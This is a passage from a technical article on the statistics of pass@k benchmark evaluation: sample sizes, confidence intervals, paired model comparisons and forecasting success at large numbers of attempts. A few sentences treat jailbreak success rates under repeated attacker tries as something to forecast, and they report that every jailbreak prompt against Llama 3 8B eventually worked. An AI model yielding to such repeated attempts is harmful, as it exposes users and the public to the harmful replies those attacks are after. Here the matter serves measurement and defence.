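| A single task | 1 | about ±64 | about ±43 |

The rule is reasonable for the mean score of a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. As Fang and colleagues note, the actual errors are smaller than these bounds, since tasks the model never solves add no noise. It is also sensible to set n as a multiple of k, because the worst-case standard error on one task depends almost entirely on the ratio n/k. It is about 50 percentage points when n = k, 33 when n = 2k, 22 when n = 4k and 11 when n = 16k.

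On a single task, though, a margin of ±43 points is nearly useless. For larger ratios of n to k, the worst-case standard error is about 0.43 × √(k/n), which follows from the approximation above at its noisiest point, p = 1/(2k). To reduce it to 10 points, n has to be about 19 times k, or roughly 150 attempts for pass@8. Researchers therefore need far more attempts per task to learn which tasks a model can solve than to estimate an average across tasks.

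The rule is also weak on small benchmarks. Fang and colleagues' own method scored a pass@k of 34.4% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, ahead of alternatives that scored between 26.9% and 32.3%. Even with 128 attempts per problem, every one of those leads is smaller than the worst-case margin of 7.9 points on each score. The actual noise is probably lower, but following the rule doesn't establish that the leads are real. (Having only 30 tasks brings a further uncertainty about how well they represent other tasks, which more attempts cannot reduce.)

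The rule gives too few attempts when k is small. For pass@1 it gives two to four, and the standard error on one task can be up to 35 percentage points with two attempts and 25 with four. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper on reducing the compute needed for long reasoning, tested how many attempts pass@1 needs on AIME 2025. The researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of the 30 problems 512 times, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those answers and recomputed the average score. The score varied by several percentage points between draws with 16 attempts per problem, and was still noisy with 32. They recommend at least 64 attempts on benchmarks this small, and used 128 for their main results.

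A lower limit of 2k does have a separate justification. The variance formula contains (1 − p)^(2k), and the argument that rules out an unbiased estimate of pass@16 from eight attempts applies to this term too: no unbiased estimate of the variance exists with fewer than 2k attempts. From 2k upwards there is one:

estimated variance = [C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)]² − C(n−c, 2k)/C(n, 2k)

For two successes in 16 attempts and k = 8, the first term is 0.233² and the second is 0, because 14 failures can't fill a group of 16. The pass@8 estimate of 76.7% therefore has an estimated standard error of 23 percentage points. When all attempts fail, this formula also returns 0, so that case still needs the confidence limit.

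A set of attempts large enough for one k also works for every smaller k, so it makes sense to choose n for the largest k of interest. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* uses 20 attempts per task during training and 128 in its deeper evaluations. If n should be two to four times k, 20 attempts are enough for scores up to about pass@5 or pass@10, and 128 are enough for pass@32 or pass@64.

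### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Running the same number of attempts on every task wastes attempts when some tasks need many more than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling until the estimated success rate is precise enough. By default, it stops when a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine test settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten planned attempts per task, this would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

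Pass@k can be very uncertain even when the success rate is estimated precisely. An interval for p from 0 to 5% meets the default standard, but pass@8 could then be anywhere from 0 to 34%. Pilditch connects this problem to pass@k and adds a safeguard. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. The interval must then be less than 1 percentage point wide, and an interval for p from 0 to 1% limits pass@8 to 7.7%. The nine settings did not trigger this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately.

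Deciding when to stop based on the results saves attempts but can bias a pass@k estimate made from the same data, because the usual formula is unbiased only if n is fixed in advance. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using a small pilot run to choose n for each task, then discarding the pilot results and making n fresh attempts.

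## Few tasks: uncertainty and model comparisons on small benchmarks

A benchmark score has random error both because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and because a different selection of tasks could have been easier or harder. Thousands of attempts at 30 mathematics problems would measure a model's success on those problems almost exactly, but would give a much less precise estimate of its success on 30 others.

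### Variance between tasks and within tasks

For pass@1, with M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the score is

variance = (B + W/n) / M

B is the variance between tasks of the true success probability p, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt at a task. Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula by assuming that the tasks are drawn independently from a larger population. More attempts per task shrink only the W term, while more tasks shrink both terms. For pass@k, B becomes the variance between tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the average single-task variance of the pass@k estimate replaces W/n.

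Whether B belongs in the error depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know how two versions of a model do on one fixed set of tasks can leave B out, and enough attempts will make the remaining error as small as the developer likes. A reader who takes the score as a sign of how the model handles tasks of this kind has to keep B in. Even if the evaluator knew p exactly for every task, an error of √(B/M) would remain. (More attempts also can't correct a benchmark whose tasks are unlike the ones the reader cares about.)

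The larger error can be estimated by dividing the standard deviation of the M single-task pass@k estimates by √M. The spread of these estimates already includes both task differences and attempt noise. The smaller error can be estimated by averaging the estimated single-task variances, dividing by M and taking the square root.

A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and 20 attempts at each task. The score was 48.3%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while the formula that includes both variation between tasks and attempt noise gave 0.073, almost three times as much. The pooled figure is also wrong if the score is meant to describe only these 20 tasks, because attempt noise alone gave 0.020. With 100 attempts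 per task, pooling would give about 0.011, but having only 20 tasks of this kind leaves a standard error of about 0.065 however many attempts the evaluator makes.

Pooling attempts also makes the interval too narrow on large benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5's 10,140 attempts at the 507 business tasks, pooling would give an interval of ±0.9 points, while resampling tasks gives ±3.7.

### A benchmark with 30 problems

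AIME, the American mathematics competition that many papers use as a benchmark, supplies 30 problems a year. Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.9 on ten of them, 0.1 on another ten and 0.01 on the last ten. Its true pass@1 is 33.7% and its true pass@8 is 54.9%. The next table gives the standard errors in percentage points, first for these tasks only and then for similar tasks, meaning a population with the same mix of difficulty:

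| Design | Pass@1, these tasks | Pass@1, similar tasks | Pass@8, these tasks | Pass@8, similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 8 attempts each | 1.6 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| 30 tasks, 16 attempts each | 1.1 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 30 tasks, 64 attempts each | 0.6 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 30 tasks, unlimited attempts | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 120 tasks, 16 attempts each | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

For pass@1 on similar tasks, attempts beyond the first eight barely reduce the error, which falls from 7.5 points to 7.3 and stays there. Extra attempts help pass@8 more because its attempt noise is larger, but its error can't fall below 6.9 points. Running 30 tasks with 64 attempts each uses 1,920 attempts, the same as running 120 tasks with 16 attempts each, but the 120-task design has roughly half the error on both scores.

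With 16 attempts per problem, a 95% interval for similar tasks runs from about 19% to 49% for pass@1 and from about 39% to 71% for pass@8. A five-point lead between two models' published AIME scores is much smaller than the width of either interval. The lead could still be real, but the two scores alone aren't enough to establish it.

### How much scores vary from run to run

Benchmarks for agents often have more tasks and fewer attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports. They tested three open models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. For each combination, the standard deviation of the score across the ten runs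 was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

Most papers on coding agents run each task once, so a reported gain of two or three points may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures match the standard formula:

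runs per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes two runs, 2 points takes nine and 1 point takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

These calculations treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Repeating runs helps much less when estimating a model's score on other, similar tasks, because more runs don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% with one of the scaffolds, and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. When each task has one attempt, B + W equals s(1 − s), where s is the true score, so the total standard error of a single run is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Subtracting the attempt variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs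 reduces the attempt noise from 1.5 points to 0.5, but reduces the total standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

### Intervals when tasks are few

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results is nearly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a model attempts 30 tasks once each and solves them all, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%. If it solves only one, the interval runs from −3% to 10%. The intervals are also generally too narrow in less extreme cases. In simulated benchmarks with 100 tasks, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5%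 of the time, and even less often with fewer tasks.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a success rate r in N independent trials, with z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (r + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/N) × √(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²)

The formula moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps some width even when r is 0 or 1. It gives 88.6% to 100% for 30 successes in 30 trials, and 0.6% to 16.7% for 1 success in 30. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior works about as well, giving 88.8% to 99.9% for 30 out of 30.

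The difference is much larger with very few trials. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that operate mobile apps, with success probabilities based on real evaluations. With three attempts at a task in one fixed setup, the normal interval contained the true success probability only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval. Most of the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the three attempts usually had the same result, which gave the normal interval zero width.

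Wilson's formula requires independent trials. It works for M tasks with one attempt each, and for pass@8 with exactly eight attempts per task, since each task then counts as either solved or unsolved. If a model solves 17 of 30 tasks within eight attempts, the Wilson interval for pass@8 on similar tasks is 39% to 73%. The formula doesn't work for 30 tasks with 16 attempts each, because using N = 480 would repeat the pooling mistake, and the per-task estimates of pass@8 are no longer all 0 or 1.

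#### Resampling whole tasks

In that case an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which simulates new benchmarks by resampling tasks from the existing one. The evaluator draws 30 tasks at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its attempts. The evaluator then computes the mean of the per-task pass@8 estimates and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these means form the 95% confidence interval.

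Resampling attempts while keeping the tasks fixed gives a far narrower interval, because it leaves out B. D'Oro and colleagues tested this on a simulated benchmark in which each task template, such as sending money to a contact, has several configurations with different data and starting screens. When they resampled only the attempts, the 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling templates raised it to 95%. They did not resample the apps, which they regard as a chosen set, so the intervals apply to new tasks in the same apps.

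A benchmark with one configuration per task doesn't need this hierarchy. Each resampled task's score already includes the noise from its attempts, so resampling the attempts too would count that noise twice. For pass@k, it would also bring back the bias of the plug-in estimator, which comes from drawing attempts with replacement.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when a benchmark has few tasks. With 30 tasks, the usual bootstrap interval is about 6% narrower than the textbook interval for a small sample, which is the mean plus or minus 2.05 standard errors. If every task has the same estimate, all the resampled benchmarks are identical and the interval has zero width.

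#### Tasks that share a source

All these methods assume that the tasks are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when they are not, using GSM-Symbolic. This benchmark turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Across repeated selections of 100 problems, a small model's pass@1 had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

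The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74. By a standard formula from survey statistics, groups of m related problems multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, which is 7.7 for groups of ten. A hundred such problems therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The SWE-bench tasks, which come from 12 code repositories, were much less alike. Differences between repositories typically accounted for only 3% of the variance in results.

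Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage from 51% to 85% with ten templates. The method fails when there are very few sources. For 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, its intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. For tasks from a single repository, they never did, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations and using it to widen the ordinary interval, which raised pass@1 coverage to between 93% and 98%. With ten templates, the same correction gave only 76% coverage for pass@16, so an adjustment that works for pass@1 may not work at larger k.

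### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models usually attempt the same tasks, which makes the difference between their scores much more precise than either score alone. A difficult set of tasks lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. The difference between the models is the mean, over the M tasks, of one model's estimate minus the other's. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these M per-task differences divided by √M.

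Suppose a second model attempts the 30 problems from the earlier example and has success probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.02 where the first had 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01. With 16 attempts per problem, the results are as follows:

| | True difference | Standard error, ignoring the pairing | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Pass@8 | 11.2 points | 10.9 points | 5.5 points |

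Without pairing, neither difference stands out from the noise. With pairing, the difference in pass@1 is almost three standard errors and the difference in pass@8 is about two. Pairing helps pass@8 less because it removes only the variance from task difficulty that the models share. It doesn't remove the noise from each model's own attempts, which makes up 87% of the remaining variance for pass@8.

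Checking whether two separate intervals overlap loses this precision. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 2.8 standard errors of the unpaired difference, although 1.96 would be enough for significance at the 5% level. Two intervals can therefore overlap widely even when the paired data show a clear difference.

Intervals that don't overlap can also mislead if they are too narrow. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, trained two models to use government data services and tested them on 145 tasks. Pass@1 rose from 17.6% to 30.9% for the smaller model and from 32.8% to 43.1% for the larger one. They call the gains statistically significant because the intervals before and after training, calculated from eight repeated runs, do not overlap. Repeated runs measure how much scores vary between attempts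 at the same tasks, so this result supports a gain only on those 145 tasks.

The published scores allow a rough check of whether the gains would hold on similar tasks. The variance of a score s is at most s(1 − s)/M, so without pairing the results by task, the standard error of the difference is at most 5.0 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger. The smaller model's gain is 2.7 times that limit, which is convincing, but the larger model's gain is only 1.8 times. Pairing would probably show that the larger model's gain is real too, but it requires the results for each task.

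The outcome of a comparison can also depend on k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's results on the 507 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The gain in pass@1 was significant, but the 95% intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, though a narrow one would rule out a large difference.

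### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri and colleagues propose ranking models by their Bayesian estimate of the success probability instead of by pass@k. With a uniform prior (all values of p equally likely beforehand), the updated distribution of p after c successes in n attempts, called the posterior, has the mean

m = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the pass rate the model would have with one extra success and one extra failure. The benchmark score is the average of m over the M tasks, and its variance is

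σ² = (1/M²) × sum over tasks of m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

A 95% credible interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96σ. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference in their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result of 1.645 means a 95% probability that the higher-scoring model is really better on these tasks.

The Bayesian score equals (n × pass@1 + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of attempts per task and pass@1 is the observed pass rate. It ranks models exactly as observed pass@1 does when all of them made the same number of attempts. Otherwise the scores are not comparable, because an observed pass@1 of 90% becomes 82% with eight attempts per task and 88.8% with 64.

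To test how quickly rankings settle, the researchers collected 80 attempts per problem from 11 models on four mathematics competitions. They resampled the attempts many times and recorded how many it took for the ranking to reach its final order and stay there. On the Harvard-MIT competition (HMMT), the Bayesian ranking settled after 44.2 attempts on average, compared with 69.5 for the best of the pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 rankings. On Brown University's competition (BrUMO), the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, neither method produced a stable ranking within 80 attempts.

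This is good evidence that pass@1 needs fewer attempts to rank models, but the comparison favours the Bayesian method because the "final order" is itself the pass@1 ranking, based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts. A pass@8 ranking that differs from it may be noisy, or it may be correct, since one model can be better on a single attempt and another better over eight. Where the pass@k rankings did reach the same order, as on HMMT and BrUMO, they needed more attempts, which is a fair sign of extra noise. Where they never reached it, the cause could be noise or a real difference in which model is better over k attempts.

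The researchers also simulated two models with true mean success probabilities of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 tasks. With 80 attempts per task, the Bayesian score ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts. That confidence applies only to which model is better on those 30 tasks. The variance σ² contains no term for differences between tasks, so in the 30-problem example above, with 16 attempts each, σ would be about 1.3 points, whereas the standard error for similar tasks was 7.4 points.

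The larger omission is coverage, the share of tasks a model can solve within k attempts. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others gets the same Bayesian score, on average, as one that solves every task half the time, because their mean success probabilities are equal. Their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%, a difference that even an exact estimate of the mean would not show.

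Scorio, the software that accompanies the paper, fills part of this gap with a Bayesian estimate of pass@k itself. It averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the posterior for each task and then averages over tasks. The prior still matters with 16 attempts per task, because a task on which all 16 fail gets an estimated pass@8 of 32%. If a third of a benchmark's tasks are ones the model can never solve, they add almost 11 points to its score, and with 64 attempts per task they still add almost 4. The interval again covers only attempt noise.

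### More tasks or more attempts

For a fixed total number of attempts, the variance formula suggests adding tasks before adding attempts per task. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) calculates how much this matters. It compares models trained with RLVR to their base models on the same tasks and tests whether the trained model falls behind at any k in the measured range. This requires an error band for the whole curve, since the test covers many values of k at once. One of the trained models, DeepScaleR, scored about 8 points above its base model at pass@1 and about 1 point below it at pass@256.

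Yang simulated evaluations from a statistical model fitted to these results and measured the test's power, the share of simulations in which it detected the loss. At a strict significance level of 1%, the power was 0.88 with 4,000 tasks and 128 attempts per task, but 0.49 with 1,000 tasks and 512 attempts per task. Both designs use the same number of attempts, slightly over a million for the two models together. The exact figures depend on the fitted model, but the reason for the gap is general. The trained model gains on some tasks and loses on others, and extra attempts on the same tasks don't average out those differences.

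Detecting small losses takes even more tasks. For ProRL, another model trained from the same base, the test at the usual 5% significance level had a power of 0.21 with 1,000 tasks and 256 attempts per task. Reaching 0.80 would take 8,000 tasks. A 30-problem competition has no realistic chance of detecting a loss this small, however many attempts the model makes.

Yang's advice applies only once n is large enough for the largest k of interest. In the paired example, with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, the difference in pass@8 between the two models has a standard error of 8.3 points. Doubling the number of problems lowers it to 5.9, and doubling the number of attempts lowers it to 5.5. Doubling the attempts helps more here because most of the error comes from attempt noise, which falls by more than half when n rises from k to 2k. From 16 attempts onwards, doubling the problems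 lowers the standard error more.

More tasks are not always available, especially when experts have to write them. Yang combined four collections of competition problems into a set of 1,060, after removing any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. An average over problems from AIME and easier competitions is more precise than a score on AIME alone, but it measures performance on the mixture and depends on each source's share of the problems.

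## Estimating pass@k for more attempts than were made

The unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts at every task, so measuring pass@10,000 directly on a benchmark of 128 tasks takes at least 1.28 million attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to forecast pass@k from fewer attempts. First, some AI systems handle billions of requests a day, and their developers need to know how often a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, would work if attackers kept trying. Here a harmful reply counts as a success, so pass@k is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply at least once in k tries. Second, developers using RLVR have to choose how many attempts to make at a hard task so that at least some of them succeed.

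### Power laws fitted to the curve

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per task with open models that are now old. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, the pass@k of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at k = 100 to 98.4% at k = 10,000. They found that many of their curves roughly followed the formula

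−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved. The formula then means that every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same number.

For example, in the same MATH data, Singh and Singh put the model's pass@16 at 66.9% and its pass@1,000 at 93.3%. A curve through the values at k = 16 and k = 100 has b = 0.42 and predicts 93.1% at k = 1,000 and 97.3% at k = 10,000. The second prediction is about one point too low, or one or two problems out of 128. A real forecast would be less accurate, because these two starting values come from 10,000 attempts per problem and contain very little noise.

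Other curves in the paper fit less well. The clearest exception is the same model's curve on MiniF2F-MATH, where the model has to write formal proofs that a proof checker can verify.

### Where the power law comes from

On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls much faster than a power law. If p = 0.1, it is 43% after 8 attempts, 19% after 16 and 3% after 32, because doubling k squares the chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an average of such curves can fall as slowly as a power law. It uses Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia, a family of small open models, on the 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed its own exponential curve, but success probabilities varied widely and many were close to zero. As k grows, the easier problems stop contributing failures, and the average depends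 on increasingly hard ones.

After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have p below roughly 1/k. The unsolved share therefore falls only as fast as the supply of such tasks runs out. Suppose the density of p, which describes how tasks are spread over the possible values, is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the result. Substituting p = z/k turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) for large k, so that

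unsolved share ≈ C · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then C = b = 1 and the unsolved share is about 1/k (the exact value is 1/(k + 1)). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law at large k, the density of p must have this shape near zero.

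The explanation also accounts for an exception. When other researchers tried to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that resisted fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the number of tries allowed, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the decline.

On a real benchmark, a power law can hold only over a limited range of k, because the number of tasks is finite. A set of 128 tasks has at most 128 different values of p, and at large enough k the hardest solvable task dominates and the curve becomes exponential. Tasks with p = 0 are never solved, so if a benchmark contains any, a formula that approaches 100% will overestimate pass@k at large k. For example, Brown and colleagues found a school mathematics problem with a wrong answer in the answer key, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts.

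### The Beta-binomial forecast

Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting a regression line through the pass@k estimates for k from 1 to n. Regression usually treats data points as independent and equally noisy, but these estimates all come from the same counts, and their noise varies with k. The curve may also not have reached its long-run slope by k = n. In their tests, regression often predicted a pass@k above 100%. Brown and colleagues avoid this last problem because the formula above can never exceed 100%, whereas the regression assumed that pass@k itself is a power of k.

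Their alternative is to estimate the distribution of p across tasks and calculate pass@k from it. They assume a Beta distribution, as Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had done. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), with two positive parameters. An α below 1 puts many tasks near p = 0, and a β below 1 puts many near p = 1. For any α and β, the chance of c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen task is

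C(n, c) · B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the density only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by k, which gives a closed form:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The ratio equals the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to k − 1, so computing it requires no special functions.

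Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of 800 tasks. It fails both attempts on 300 tasks, succeeds once on 200 and succeeds twice on 300. A Beta distribution with α = β = 1/2 fits these counts exactly. The forecast for eight attempts is

pass@8 = 1 − (1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 × 11/12 × 13/14 × 15/16) = 1 − 0.196 = 80.4%

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a task where all the earlier ones failed. This chance rises from 1/2 to 15/16 because the tasks still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. The same formula gives 93.0% for pass@64 and 98.2% for pass@1,000. At large k the unsolved share falls as k^(−α), so quadrupling the attempts halves it here.

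### How accurate the forecasts have been

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data with 10,000 recorded attempts per task. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts with the values from all the attempts. The Beta-binomial forecasts came closest across models and datasets. An earlier method, based on work by Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution. It consistently underestimated the values at large k.

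In a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total, the Beta-binomial forecast for pass@1,000 was typically off by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. But this was an easy test for the Beta-binomial method, because its main assumption was exactly true. The simulated success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1.

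They also changed how attempts are allocated, always giving the next one to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. Choosing n based on the results would bias the usual pass@k formula, but it doesn't invalidate the Beta-binomial fit. The choice depends only on results already seen, so it multiplies the probability of the data by a factor that contains neither α nor β. Extra attempts at hard tasks help because a large-k forecast depends mostly on the tasks near p = 0. In a simulation where half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, giving every task the same number of attempts led to forecasts that were too high, because the fit could not distinguish impossible tasks from merely difficult ones.

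Tironi and colleagues tested a more flexible version, a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They used a standard criterion that accepts an extra component only if it improves the fit enough. Their data covered 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 attempts per task. The next table compares the mixture's average error, in percentage points, with that of the plug-in estimator when forecasting pass@60 from five attempts per task. The plug-in estimator is too low on average, but it can produce a number when k is above n.

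| Benchmarks | Groups | Tasks in each | Plug-in error | Beta mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025 | 80 | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Five other mathematics competitions | 20 | 30 to 53 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level questions | 4 | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The gain over the plug-in comes from using all the tasks together to estimate how p varies, instead of estimating each p separately from five attempts. The extra flexibility contributed little, since the criterion selected a single Beta distribution, which is Kazdan and colleagues' model, in 95% of all fits.

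A single forecast is less precise than the average error of 4.6 points might suggest. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 95% intervals from five attempts per problem were on average 25 points wide for pass@60 and 30 points wide for pass^60. For all 20 models, the intervals contained the score measured from 80 attempts. This is a lenient test, because the intervals allow for a different selection of problems, while the measured score used the same 30. The intervals also assume the Beta shape is correct, so they don't include the error from a wrong shape. The direct estimator, which Tironi and colleagues prefer whenever n is at least k, doesn't need this assumption.

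### Different distributions, identical counts

The example with 800 tasks shows what can go wrong. A Beta distribution fits its counts exactly, but so do two very different distributions:

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of tasks at 0, two thirds at 0.75 | 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Beta distribution with α = β = 1/2 | 50% | 62.5% | 80.4% | 93.0% |
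| Two thirds of tasks at 0.25, one third at 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 93.3% | over 99.9% |

In all three cases, two attempts per task produce no successes on 37.5% of tasks, one success on 25% and two on 37.5%. Testing eight million tasks instead of 800 would measure these percentages more precisely but would not help choose between the rows. A third attempt at each task would help, because the model would fail all three attempts on about 34% of tasks in the first row, 31% in the second and 28% in the third.

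Singh and Singh prove that this problem is general. The chance of c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n. The distribution of counts across tasks therefore determines only the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Pass@k depends on the first k moments. When k is larger than n, the counts don't determine all of these, because distributions that agree on the first n moments usually differ on the rest.

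This is a stronger result than the lack of an unbiased estimate for k above n. A biased estimate could still approach the right answer as the number of tasks grew, but here even unlimited tasks leave a range of possible answers. Unlimited tasks don't determine the power law's exponent either. Singh and Singh construct two smooth densities that give exactly the same counts for a chosen n, but the unsolved share eventually falls as 1/k² in one and as 1/k in the other.

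There are exceptions. If both attempts at each task in an unlimited supply always had the same result, p could only be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same for every k. The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. On a fixed list of tasks, each p is a definite number that could be found with enough attempts, but n attempts give only a rough estimate.

#### A simple bound

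Let u be the share of tasks that remain unsolved after n attempts. Setting sampling error aside, u alone is enough to show that the share unsolved after k > n attempts lies between u^(k/n) and u. The upper limit holds because further attempts can't make a solved task unsolved, and the lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality.

If 40% of tasks stay unsolved after eight attempts, between 0.4^8 = 0.07% and 40% will stay unsolved after 64, so pass@64 is between 60% and 99.9%. It is 60% if the model always fails on 40% of the tasks and always succeeds on the others. It is 99.9% if the model has the same 10.8% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

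The full counts would easily distinguish these two extremes. In the first case every task has either no successes or eight, and in the second almost all tasks have two or fewer. Using all the counts therefore narrows the range of possible pass@k values, though usually not to a single value.

### How wide the range is in practice

To find out how much this matters, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per task. They calculated the counts that an unlimited number of similar tasks would produce with n = 16, then found the smallest and largest shares of tasks that could remain unsolved at k = 1,000 given those counts. They repeated the calculation with n = 64.

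| Benchmark and Llama 3 model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from n = 16 | Largest ÷ smallest | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

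With 16 attempts per task, the unsolved share is therefore uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. Tasks with small but positive p cause much of the difficulty. A task with p = 0.005 fails 16 attempts in a row 92% of the time, so it looks almost the same as an impossible one, yet 1,000 attempts would solve it 99% of the time.

These factors can be misleading about pass@k itself. For the 70B model on MATH, the factor of 2,612 corresponds to a pass@1,000 between 92% and almost 100%, a range of less than 8 points. The programming benchmark has the smallest factor but the widest range in points, from 22.5% to 49.7%. The range in points matters when comparing the coverage of two models, while the factor matters when counting how many harmful requests still fail after 1,000 tries.

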